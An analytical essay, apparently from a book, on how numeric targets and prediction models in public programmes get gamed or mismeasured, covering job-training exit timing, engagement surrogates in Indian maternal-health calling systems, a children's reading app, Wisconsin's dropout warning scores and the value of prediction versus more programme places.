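The US had similar trouble with job training long before agencies used machine learning. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, about 600 local agencies trained unemployed and low-income people. States paid bonuses to agencies that met numerical targets for measures such as the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme.

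The programme recorded whether each trainee had a job on the day they officially left, and staff could set that day up to 90 days after the training ended. Suppose 50 out of 100 trainees have jobs when their training ends. Over the next 90 days, eight of them lose those jobs and ten other trainees find work. If the agency records everyone as leaving on day 90, it reports 52 people in work. If it records the first 50 as leaving immediately and the other ten as leaving on the day they find a job, it reports 60, even though the trainees' actual employment is the same in both cases.

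Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed trainees' exits to increase their bonuses. They tended to sign out trainees with jobs promptly and keep unemployed trainees enrolled longer. The timing also shifted around the end of the accounting year, when an agency that had already met its target could report its failures without losing its bonus. Courty and Marschke estimate that this practice reduced the benefit of the training itself, which suggests that it took up staff time or affected decisions about trainees.

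An agency could also raise its numbers by enrolling people who would find work anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming. The evidence that this does serious harm is weaker. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used a randomised evaluation of the programme to compare the official measures with the effect of training on later earnings. The two were only weakly related, and in some cases a better official result went with a smaller effect. Agencies did respond to the targets, but the researchers found that cream-skimming made little difference to the programme's total benefit.

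If a person's chance of finding a job barely predicts how much training will help them, an agency that picks the most employable applicants gets people with about average gains. The choice still matters to the applicants it turns away. Staff may also resist targets that reward picking the most employable. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, and found that its caseworkers favoured the least employable applicants despite such targets.

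None of these agencies had a model to reverse-engineer, and Colombia's score was a fixed formula filled in from interviews. So an agency can have this fault without engagement software, as long as money is attached to a measure and someone who gains from the measure also controls the record. Replacing a machine-learned score with a simple points system would not remove either condition.

Prediction systems do change how gaming develops. A single national model can have the same loophole everywhere, while a trick that worked in one training centre had to spread by word of mouth. Colombia's formula shows, however, that a points system can also reach millions of people. A model with a thousand inputs is easier to keep secret than a target that managers have to meet. And when a team retrains on recent records, the next model learns from the manipulated answers.

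### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Frequent retraining can fail to stop the damage from manipulation, even though it lets the model learn that a feature no longer means what it did. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, using parameters chosen so that manipulation does a lot of damage. The ordinary model had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining moved weight away from the manipulated feature and people stopped manipulating it, but the error was still about 1,490. The feature was then informative again, so the next retraining put the weight back. The weights were still switching back and forth after a thousand rounds. Each model fit the previous round's data well, so it would have passed the usual accuracy test. The robust rule had an error of about 7 on both the training data and the manipulated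 data.

In other simulations, retraining stabilizes, especially when the team keeps all the old data instead of only the latest round's. But a team whose outcomes take a year to arrive can't wait for dozens of rounds.

Keeping the formula secret did work in Nairobi, at least for a week at a time. When the app asked people to act like high earners without showing them the formula, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, both of which lowered their payment. Across all the rules, about 61% of the estimated changes in behavior lowered the payment when the formula was secret, while 75% raised it when the formula was shown. Many of the individual estimates were imprecise, but people evidently didn't guess the rules well.

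Secrecy is less effective against someone with time and a lot to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a scam artist who spent months studying a phone lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy would not have helped much in Colombia either, where the break in scores appeared after officials learned the formula. Those officials ran the interviews and held the scoring program, so hiding the formula from applicants would have kept it from the people least able to abuse it. The government also can't hide its payment rules from Medicare's insurers, who have to know how they will be paid before they can bid.

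Applicants have a claim to know why an agency refused them. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a phone company that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

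The most useful explanation for an applicant is often how a different answer would have changed the result, but the same information helps people manipulate the score. The Kenyan trial gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by disclosing the rule. Compared with keeping an ordinary rule secret, showing it to people raised the typical error by 23%, while showing them the robust rule instead raised it by 9%. An agency that refuses to explain its score because people would exploit it should therefore compare its secret rule with the best rule it could publish, and the difference may be modest.

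The published rules in Nairobi also had to be simple. Focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the researchers used at most three features and wrote the formula in whole numbers, such as five shillings for every ten calls. The app had a calculator that showed how much users would earn for different behaviour. A model with a thousand inputs might predict better, but an agency could not explain it to an applicant in two sentences.

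An agency could also rely more on records that neither the applicant nor the local office can alter, though the phone experiment didn't test this. It can tell people that their payroll records count without making those records much easier to change. This has a drawback too, because people with few official records may be the ones the programme is most meant to reach.

The 9% figure also leaves out a benefit of openness. An applicant who learns that the agency's records still list a car they sold three years ago can have the entry corrected, which makes the score more accurate. The participants in Nairobi had little to correct, because the app logged their calls and texts automatically.

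## Testing whether more engagement produced more welfare

Welfare programmes can benefit from engagement companies' habit of testing a change on randomly chosen users before adopting it. Kilkari, a service run by India's health ministry with a non-profit, makes weekly recorded calls to millions of pregnant women and new mothers, normally at random times of day. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested software that learns when each woman tends to answer. About 6,500 women got calls at the times it chose, and a similar number kept the random times. Over two weeks, the first group answered 46.3% of calls and the second 44.8%. If the software had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 0.06% of the time (p = 0.0006). Few social programmes find out within two weeks whether a small change has worked.

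Two weeks is too short to see whether anyone's health improved. The outcome measured was the share of call attempts answered, which the phone system records for free. Kilkari tries each message up to nine times, so a woman who answers on the second attempt instead of the third raises that share without hearing any more messages. The comparison also left out women who had dropped out of the service. If a team checks twenty such measures, one will probably look like a success by chance.

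### When an early outcome can stand in for a later one

Answered calls are a surrogate here, an early and easily measured outcome used to judge an effect on a later one. A well-known case from medicine shows that surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. In a later randomised trial, the drugs did suppress the beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

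For a programme that phones mothers to encourage them to listen to health messages, the effect on health has two parts:

effect on health = (added listening × health gain per unit of added listening) + effect by any other route

The team can use listening instead of health as the outcome only if it knows how much *added* listening improves health and the calls affect health in no other way. A correlation between listening and health doesn't establish either condition.

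Suppose 30% of regular listeners take calcium tablets, compared with 20% of other mothers, and phone calls raise the share of regular listeners by 10 percentage points. If listening causes the whole gap, calcium use will rise by one percentage point. If well-organised mothers both listen more and take more tablets, the rise might be half a point. If the extra listeners leave the phone on the table while the message plays, there will be no rise. The calls could also have effects that don't depend on listening. A health worker might mention calcium during the call, or a mother who has just spoken to a health worker might skip a clinic visit.

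The best evidence for a surrogate is a set of earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome it stands in for, and found that larger gains in one went with larger gains in the other. Even then, the relationship may hold only for similar programmes. If a charity started paying women to keep the phone on, listening would rise, but it would no longer indicate welfare in the same way.

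### Choosing whom to call in India

After several years of work, a project in India tested whether its surrogate, engagement, tracked health behaviour. The project supported mMitra, a free programme that sends mothers recorded messages of one to two minutes, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but can reach only a few hundred a week. ARMMAN and Google researchers built a system called SAHELI to choose which mothers get a call. It ran as a research project from spring 2020 to summer 2025, entered regular service at ARMMAN in April 2022, and served more than 350,000 mothers.

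The system counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It treats the choice of whom to call as a "restless bandit" problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, a gambler with limited coins has to decide which machines to play. In the restless version, each machine keeps changing even when nobody plays it, just as a woman may start or stop listening even if nobody calls her.

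Consider a woman who isn't listening this week. Let p be the chance that she listens next week without a call, and a the chance with one. Let q be the chance that, once she is listening, she also listens the following week. A call raises her chance of listening next week by a − p. If she does listen, her chance for the week after is higher by q − p than it would otherwise have been, then by (q − p)² the week after that, and so on. Adding up these gains gives

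extra weeks of listening from one call = (a − p) / (1 − (q − p))

| | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Listens next week without a call (p) | 40% | 10% |
| Listens next week with a call (a) | 60% | 25% |
| Keeps listening once she has started (q) | 50% | 90% |
| Extra weeks of listening from one call | 0.22 | 0.75 |

In this invented example, a model of predicted response would choose A, and so would a planner who looked only one week ahead, since a call raises A's chance of listening by 20 percentage points and B's by 15. But a call to B adds more than three times as much listening, because B tends to keep listening once she has started, while A starts and stops regardless of what anyone does.

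SAHELI ranks women by their Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest reward for *not* calling her that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling. The index equals the number of extra weeks in the table if each week of listening is worth one point, later weeks count in full, and calls do little for women who already listen. SAHELI, however, gives later weeks less weight. Finding the best schedule for thousands of women would take too much computation, so each week the system picks the women with the highest indices, a shortcut that usually comes close to the best schedule.

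In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) simulated a population in which some women return on their own and others leave for good. In that simulation, planning one week ahead could do worse than choosing at random. In their real pilot, about 48% of the women had less than a 20% chance of starting to listen again unaided.

These chances are hard to estimate. *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) points out that mMitra sends one message a week for 72 weeks, so there isn't time to learn about each woman from scratch. For the pilot, Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening patterns, then used registration details such as age, education and income to place each new woman in a group. A few groups had no usable records of what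 happened after a service call, so the researchers had to fill in the missing values.

### Training the model for its decisions

For the first version of SAHELI, the researchers tuned a model until its predicted chances matched past listening as closely as possible, then calculated the indices from those predictions. But if health workers can make 300 calls, mixing up the women ranked 20th and 30th doesn't matter, since both get a call. Errors around 300th place matter more because they can change who gets called, yet ordinary training doesn't give them extra weight.

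"Decision-focused" training adjusts the prediction model to raise an estimate of how much the women would listen. For each adjustment, the computer converts the predicted chances into indices, uses the indices to produce a list of calls, and estimates how much listening would result from that list. The estimate comes from past records, reweighted much as a researcher would reweight an old trial to assess a new targeting rule. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) found in tests on earlier ARMMAN data that this training made the predictions slightly less accurate but the resulting lists much better.

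The list is better only by the final measure, which gives one point for each week of listening. Suppose one woman has no other source of medical advice, and a week of messages gives her a 10% chance of starting calcium tablets. Another sees a doctor every month, and for her the chance is 1%. A call would add 0.3 weeks of listening for the first woman and 0.5 for the second. The system will call the second, although calling the first would do six times as much to increase calcium use. Decision-focused training corrects the mismatch between accurate predictions and listening but not the one between listening and health, so it would make the system more reliable at choosing the second woman.

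The team could in principle have used a health outcome as the final measure, but someone has to call a mother to find out whether she takes calcium. The phone system already records every woman's listening each week.

### Two trials that measured listening

The pilot began in April 2021 and randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. One group got no extra calls. In another, health workers called an average of 225 women a week in order of enrolment, as non-profits often do. In the third, they called the same number of women, chosen by the restless-bandit system. A later trial randomly assigned 9,000 women to no calls, calls chosen by a two-stage model, or calls chosen by a decision-focused one.

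Both trials counted "engagement drops", the total weeks of listening that a group lost compared with its starting level.

| How ARMMAN chose whom to call | Calls a week | Drops prevented, compared with no calls | Reduction in drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: order of enrolment | 225 | 101 | 5% |
| Pilot: restless bandit | 225 | 622 | 32% |
| Second trial: two-stage model | 300 | 181 | 10% |
| Second trial: decision-focused model | 300 | 560 | 31% |

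In the pilot, the restless-bandit group did better than the group without calls (p = 0.044), while calling women in order of enrolment had no detectable effect (p = 0.74). The choice of women therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, although the direct comparison between the two ways of choosing was less certain (p = 0.098). Results also varied between trials. The pilot's system prevented 32% of drops and the later model prevented 10%, although both were two-stage.

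The calls chosen by the system cut lost listening by about a third, but they raised total listening by less than 3%. About 3,660 women in the pilot's no-call group were listening at the start, and if they had all continued for the full seven weeks, they would have listened for about 25,600 weeks in total. The group lost 1,944 of those weeks. In a group of the same size, the system's calls saved 622 weeks, or about 0.4 of a week per call. Whether that was worth a health worker's time depends on what a week of listening does for a mother and her baby.

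### From listening to calcium tablets

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) reports the first attempt to test whether more engagement improved welfare. The trial included 60,464 women, about 12,000 of whom got calls between November 2022 and February 2023. The calls clearly increased listening, by an average of 7.4 seconds per message, or about a minute and a half over the next twelve messages. Several months later, interviewers asked some of the women 20 questions about health and their use of the programme. Those in the call group scored slightly better on most questions, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

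The researchers then compared 218 of the women whose listening had risen after the call with similar women who hadn't been called. This comparison is biased in favour of the calls, because women whose listening rises for any reason may be more interested in health advice. Even so, the difference in total score was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The strongest result on a health question concerned how a baby responds when its mother smiles or talks (p = 0.002).

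In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tried again with clearer questions and 34,453 women who had registered in late 2023. In each half of the trial, the decision-focused system selected 4,495 women for a call, but health workers phoned only those in the treatment half. After the births, interviewers who didn't know which women had been called asked both groups about their health and their babies. The main results cover 22 outcomes for the first two of three cohorts, and the table gives seven of those outcomes.

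| Survey question | Without calls | With calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still takes calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still takes iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Gives a birth weight of 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knows the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.99 |
| Can name the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.47 |
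| Says a baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.10 |

Verma and colleagues conclude in their account of the whole project that greater engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviour. Both their account and the 2025 study describe the first three results as statistically significant, although the iron result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The birth-weight result reflects how heavy the babies were, or how heavy their mothers said they were, though Dasgupta and colleagues interpret it as better knowledge. Almost every mother in both groups knew her baby's weight. Interviewers asked for the weight and scored the answer as correct if it was 2.5 kilograms or more, the usual threshold for a healthy weight, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 kilograms got no credit. Heavier babies would be a more valuable result than better-informed mothers, but they could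 also mean that the surveyed women in the call group had healthier pregnancies to begin with.

### Counting the chances of a false positive

With 22 outcomes and a 5% threshold, a programme that does nothing will produce 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 "significant" results on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting two or more is

1 − 0.95²² − 22 × 0.05 × 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.30

Two of the study's results, calcium and birth weight, had p-values below 0.05. A useless programme would produce at least two such results about three times in ten. The smallest p-value, 0.008, is also less impressive among so many tests, since chance would produce at least one that small about 16% of the time.

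The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of outcomes. Here that gives 0.05 / 22 = 0.0023, and none of the results passes. The correction is strict, especially when outcomes are related, as iron and calcium use are, and failing it doesn't prove that the calls had no effect. Fifteen of the 22 outcomes favoured the women who got calls, and 22 coin tosses would give at least 15 heads about 7% of the time. The estimated gain in calcium use is 6.2 points, with a margin of error from about half a point to 12 points.

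Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove the bias from a comparison. In the 2024 study, the result about babies' responses had a p-value of 0.002, just low enough to pass a Bonferroni threshold for 20 questions. But that comparison had selected women whose listening rose. When interviewers in the second study asked a similar question, 72.4% of the women who got calls answered correctly, compared with 69.7% of the others (p = 0.41).

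Calls raised listening in the third cohort, but there was no significant difference in health outcomes. The researchers suggest that these women already listened more than the others, so further listening taught them little. This is plausible because the messages repeat important advice. But the researchers judged the cohort's listening from data collected during the trial, and being able to set aside a cohort after seeing such data gives a team another way to find a favourable result by luck. If the researchers' explanation is right, the health gain from added listening depends on how much women already listen, so the system can't count every added week as equally valuable.

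### Who was left to answer the survey

The survey also compared two groups that were selected differently. Of the 4,495 women selected in the treatment half, only the 3,469 who answered the service call could take part in the survey. Women in the other half received no service call, so they didn't have to answer one to be surveyed. Women who answer a call from a health worker may be more likely to have their own phone, spare time or an interest in medical advice, all of which could be associated with taking calcium. The researchers matched women in the two groups by their Whittle indices, but women with the same index can still differ in whether they answer the phone.

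The published counts allow a rough estimate of the bias. After excluding women who had given birth too early, the survey reached 701 of 1,496 women in the call group (46.9%) and 850 of 1,901 in the comparison group (44.7%). Assuming that the service calls didn't affect who answered the survey, about 19% of the surveyed comparison group were women who would have missed a service call. If these women took calcium half as often as the rest, this alone would produce a gap of about 3 points, nearly half of the 6.2 observed. Even if none of them took calcium, the gap would be only 5.8 points, so selection alone can't easily explain the whole difference, though selection and chance together could.

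Dasgupta and colleagues left out the women who missed their service call because including them would dilute the effect. A team can correct for dilution without breaking the randomisation by surveying a random sample of all the women selected in both halves, whether or not they answered, and dividing the difference between the halves by the share of the treatment half who answered. If calcium use were 3 points higher across the whole treatment half and 77% had answered, the effect on those who answered would be 3 / 0.77, or 3.9 points, provided that an unanswered call has no effect.

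Even if the calcium result is real, listening may not have caused it. The calls included encouragement and advice from a health worker, and that conversation may have done more for calcium use than the recordings. The women who got the calls were no better at naming the pills that prevent anaemia or strengthen bones, and they were only slightly more likely to say they listened regularly (72.8% against 71.3%, p = 0.66). The earlier study's extra minute and a half of messages also seems a small cause for a six-point rise.

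The result also doesn't show that the software chose the right women, because the health trial had no group of women chosen for calls by another method. The pilot had made that comparison for listening. Calling 4,495 women picked at random might have improved health as much.

A new trial could answer most of these questions with a few changes. The team would name calcium use as its main outcome before starting and add a group with randomly chosen calls. It would need to interview about 850 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in calcium use from 24% to 30%. The margins of error in the 2025 study suggest that its main results rest on about 500 women who got no calls and 450 who did.

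### Whether the messages themselves help

Earlier studies gave the project reason to expect health benefits. Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 2016 randomised trial of mMitra that found the messages improved babies' birth weight and mothers' knowledge of infant care. They also cite a 2020 study that found better knowledge and practices among low-income women. That study was "pseudo-randomised", meaning it assigned women by a rule that only resembles a random draw.

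This evidence supports offering the programme, but it is a weaker guide to the value of phoning women who are already enrolled, because it compares receiving messages with receiving none. The calls get women who have already heard many messages to listen a little more, and the first message about calcium probably has more effect than the tenth.

Listening also matters in Kilkari because the service automatically drops women who listen to less than 25% of the messages for six weeks in a row (Lalan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*). More than half of the women who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were no longer in the program within six months. Keeping a woman above the 25% limit preserves her access to the messages, regardless of what she learns in a particular week.

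The same researchers proposed software to decide which Kilkari users should get a reminder call and which a home visit from a community health worker, again to maximise time spent listening. In early campaigns, listening rose by 16% after visits and 5% after automated reminders. Listening time could easily understate the benefit of a visit, because a health worker can also notice warning signs in a pregnancy or arrange a clinic appointment, and the software would count only the extra listening. If visits cost more than about three times as much as reminders, ranking the two by listening per rupee would put reminders first.

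### More stories in a children's reading app

An education company in India also tested software by measuring how much people used its product, Freadom, an app with short illustrated stories for children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read in English. Editors used to choose the stories for each school grade. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) replaced the editors' choices in one section of the app with a recommender that learns each child's tastes from past use. They randomly assigned 7,750 users to the old or new version for two weeks in summer 2021 and compared the 3,023 who opened the app during that time.

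The label was a score the researchers had designed with the company. A child earned 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting it and 0.3 for looking at its description. As in the Swedish job trial, the measured gain was much larger in the part of the service that the team had changed. The score rose by 60% in the section with personalised stories and by 14% across the whole app.

About two-thirds of the overall rise came from sections that the trial hadn't changed. Finding a good story may have encouraged children to look for others elsewhere in the app. But the 14% has a standard error of 7 points, so the gain in the other sections could also be due to chance.

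In the Freadom trial, estimated reading time rose by 20% over the fortnight, from 12.7 to 15.2 minutes per child, an increase of 2.5 minutes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes an invented trial of a reading app for a school district. Pupils use the app for 15 minutes a day and take the same reading test as other pupils at the end of term. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the cost. Over ten school days, those pupils would use the app for 150 minutes, 60 times the added reading in the Freadom trial. A trial with about 400 pupils in each group could detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, but there is little reason to expect a gain that large from 2.5 extra minutes of reading a fortnight.

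Agrawal and colleagues say they had no measure of learning and couldn't tell what the children would otherwise have done with the time. The extra minutes probably helped if the app replaced cartoons, but may not have if it replaced a book or a conversation in English. The company assumed that using the app more helps children learn, and after the trial it gave the recommender to every eligible user. Users needed at least 60 past interactions with stories to be eligible, because the software needs a long record to learn from. Only about 15% of users had that many, so the recommender wasn't given to children who rarely used the app, who may have needed the most practice.

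Each story in the app ends with an optional quiz of three to five questions about it, and the scores are closer to a measure of learning than whether the child finished the story. They would be an awkward label to train on, because children can skip the quiz and would score higher if the app offered them easier stories. But the company could give a random sample of children in both groups the same short passage and questions, and use the answers to check whether higher engagement goes with better reading.

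A later Freadom trial measured use over a longer period. In *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 138 schools, with more than 9,000 pupils, either to take part in a reading contest or to carry on as usual. The 1,000 children who finished the most stories won a set of books. During the contest, children in the contest schools read 45% more stories than the others. In the following 12 weeks, with no prize on offer, they read 75% more.

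The researchers reasonably treat this as a sign of habit, because the difference outlasted the reward. But the 75% difference is small in absolute terms, at 0.7 versus 0.4 stories per child in 12 weeks. The researchers again measured stories, visits and continued use, but did not test reading skill. A contest that counts finished stories also gives children a reason to choose short, easy ones or tap through to the last page, so use during the contest may be an even weaker sign of learning than use at other times.

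### Who chose engagement as the measure

These projects may have adopted engagement measures because people brought them from advertising and online platforms, or because usage logs were the only data that arrived every week. The history of SAHELI's measure better supports the second explanation. For *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (2023), Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues spent three months in Mumbai observing and interviewing people who worked on what is evidently the same programme, though the paper disguises the organisations' names. They report that the health non-profit defined engagement as listening to one message a week for at least 30 seconds, and that the technology company worked with it on the details. The non-profit had worried about falling engagement before the software existed, and had compared text messages with phone calls as ways to raise it.

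Commerce more clearly influenced the choice of method. Mate and colleagues note that predicting who will drop out of a health programme closely resembles "churn prediction", which phone companies and banks use to find customers who are about to leave. Their first model for ARMMAN flagged women likely to drop out, but it couldn't be used to choose which of them to call in a given week. After further work with the non-profit, they switched to restless bandits.

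The Freadom researchers cite the success of Netflix and Spotify as a reason to try personalised recommendations in education. In the contest paper, they note that people sometimes compare the hold of entertainment and social media apps on their users to addiction, and suggest that schools could adapt some of the same techniques. They used engagement as the label, however, because they couldn't observe learning.

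Research on commercial workplaces suggests that neither a person's background nor the available data fully determines what a team measures. In six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas (2019) found that people kept renegotiating the problem they were trying to solve and rarely discussed its ethical side openly. Christin compared newsrooms in New York and Paris that used similar software to track readers' clicks, and found that journalists in the two cities understood and used the numbers quite differently. So a health charity that adopts an engagement measure may not use it the way a platform does.

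This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of staff who have worked in advertising or on platforms. The SAHELI and Freadom teams combined technical researchers with a partner that already cared about usage, and they all had far better data on usage than on health or learning. Either the people involved or the available data could explain why the teams chose to predict usage. A researcher could test this by giving several teams the same programme and records, including a small sample of real outcomes, and seeing whether people from engagement companies choose to predict usage more often than people from public health or teaching. If all the teams chose usage, hiring different people would do little good, and the money would be better spent on collecting outcome data.

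## Deciding whether to launch, keep or stop the system

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 and ran it for eleven years. The predictions were good, but it is still unclear whether they helped anyone to graduate. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, such as test scores, race and family income, to predict the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labelled the pupil as low, moderate or high risk, and schools could look up the results on a website.

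*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk labels of about 215,000 pupils with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of the high-risk ones. However, the system failed a version of the equal-score check. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, it gave White pupils about a 35% chance of graduating and other pupils closer to 60%. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest predicted chances first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of others who were just as likely to graduate.

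To estimate whether the labels led to useful help, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly alike except for the label, so the label probably caused any difference in their graduation rates. Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 2-point fall to an 11.6-point rise.

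A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no gain. The comparison could also miss some benefit, because counsellors who read the scores and ignored the labels would have treated pupils on both sides of the line alike.

The department advised schools to start with the high-risk pupils. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department didn't prescribe what schools should do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. So if the labels had little effect, there is no way to tell whether the pupils got no extra help or got help that didn't work.

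### What the individual scores added

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the department knew about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, spending and local incomes. From a separate group of about 40,000 pupils, each model picked the 11% with the lowest predicted chances of graduating on time. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model.

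The full model was better at finding pupils who would not graduate on time, with 39 in every hundred compared with 32. The researchers argue that this makes no difference to the result. If counselling raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it produces five extra graduates per hundred pupils in either group.

That conclusion depends on counselling having the same effect on everyone. If it instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time to do so, it would produce 4.9 extra graduates per hundred pupils counselled with the full model and 4 with the school-level one. The school-level model could also produce more graduates than the full model. The pupils it picked had better attendance and test results, so they were closer to graduating and might have responded more to counselling,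 as students with middling chances seem to have done in the New York reminder trials.

A ranking of schools can also direct help that a list of individuals can't, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's 500 or so high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that the school-level approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Its main weakness is that it misses struggling pupils in good schools. The approach works in Wisconsin because rich and poor families live in different districts, and the researchers warn against applying the result to somewhere like New York City.

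Individual labels can also do harm that an accuracy test doesn't measure. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), one former student said that listing children as high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to school districts, it said it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. In a notice on its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page, it told schools to keep using local data in the meantime.

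### A better model or more places

A department in Wisconsin's position could improve its model or hire more counsellors. Suppose a programme has 500 places, each costing €600 a year, and 40% of the people its model selects are in need, so it reaches 200 people in need. With a better model that raised the share to 50%, it would reach 250. It could instead keep the old model and add 200 places. These would go to people further down the ranking, of whom perhaps 30% are in need, so the total would rise to 260.

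If the better model costs €200,000 to build, lasts five years and needs €20,000 a year in upkeep, it costs €60,000 a year in total.

| | People in need reached | Extra cost a year | Cost per extra person in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current programme | 200 | | |
| Better model, 500 places | 250 | €60,000 | €1,200 |
| Current model, 700 places | 260 | €120,000 | €2,000 |

The extra places reach more people, but the better model is cheaper per person. It loses that advantage if it costs more than €100,000 a year. For example, if the programme had to rebuild it every two years, it would cost €120,000 a year, or €2,400 per extra person in need. The table also leaves out the 140 people in the new places who aren't in need. If the help does them some good, the places are worth more than the table shows.

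Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns this comparison into a general quantity, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from more places ÷ gain from better prediction

In the example, the ratio is 60 / 50 = 1.2. An agency should add places if that costs less than 1.2 times as much as the better model. Here it costs twice as much, so the comparison favors the better model.

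In Perdomo's simplest case, people's gains from the programme follow a bell curve and the ratio for small changes is

ratio = γ / α

where α is the share of the population the programme can serve and γ is the square root of the share of variation in gains that the model explains. If a model explains only 4% of the variation (γ = 0.2) and the programme has room for 2% of people, the ratio is 10. A small step in access is then worth ten times as much as an equal step in prediction. Perdomo would call such a model "good enough" unless places were extremely expensive, although it predicts very little.

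*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies programmes that try to find the people in most need. In its theory, better prediction matters most when an agency can barely rank people by need or already ranks them almost perfectly. Most real systems are in between, where adding places to the programme usually does more good than an equal improvement in accuracy.

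They tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and the model explained 15% of the variation in how long spells lasted. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the model found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and with places for 25% it found 56%. These results imply that about 42% of the people selected for the first places were long-term unemployed, compared with 28% of those selected for the added places, much as in the invented programme. Even a perfect model could find only two-thirds of the long-term unemployed with places for 10% of jobseekers, because the rest wouldn't have places. To find three-quarters with the existing model, the service would need places for about 40% of jobseekers.

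Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree with only four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper. The share of long-term unemployed people it found was 1% to 8% lower, depending on the number of places. An employment service could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and caseworkers could explain every score.

The German study counts how many people are found, but they may not be the people the programme can help. Perdomo's version counts gains instead, but assumes that a model can predict them directly.

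### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Perdomo restricts the argument to things that mostly do people good, such as vaccines or tutoring. Amsterdam's Smart Check, however, selected welfare applicants for investigation, so expanding it would have put more people under suspicion. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed while they work. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors.

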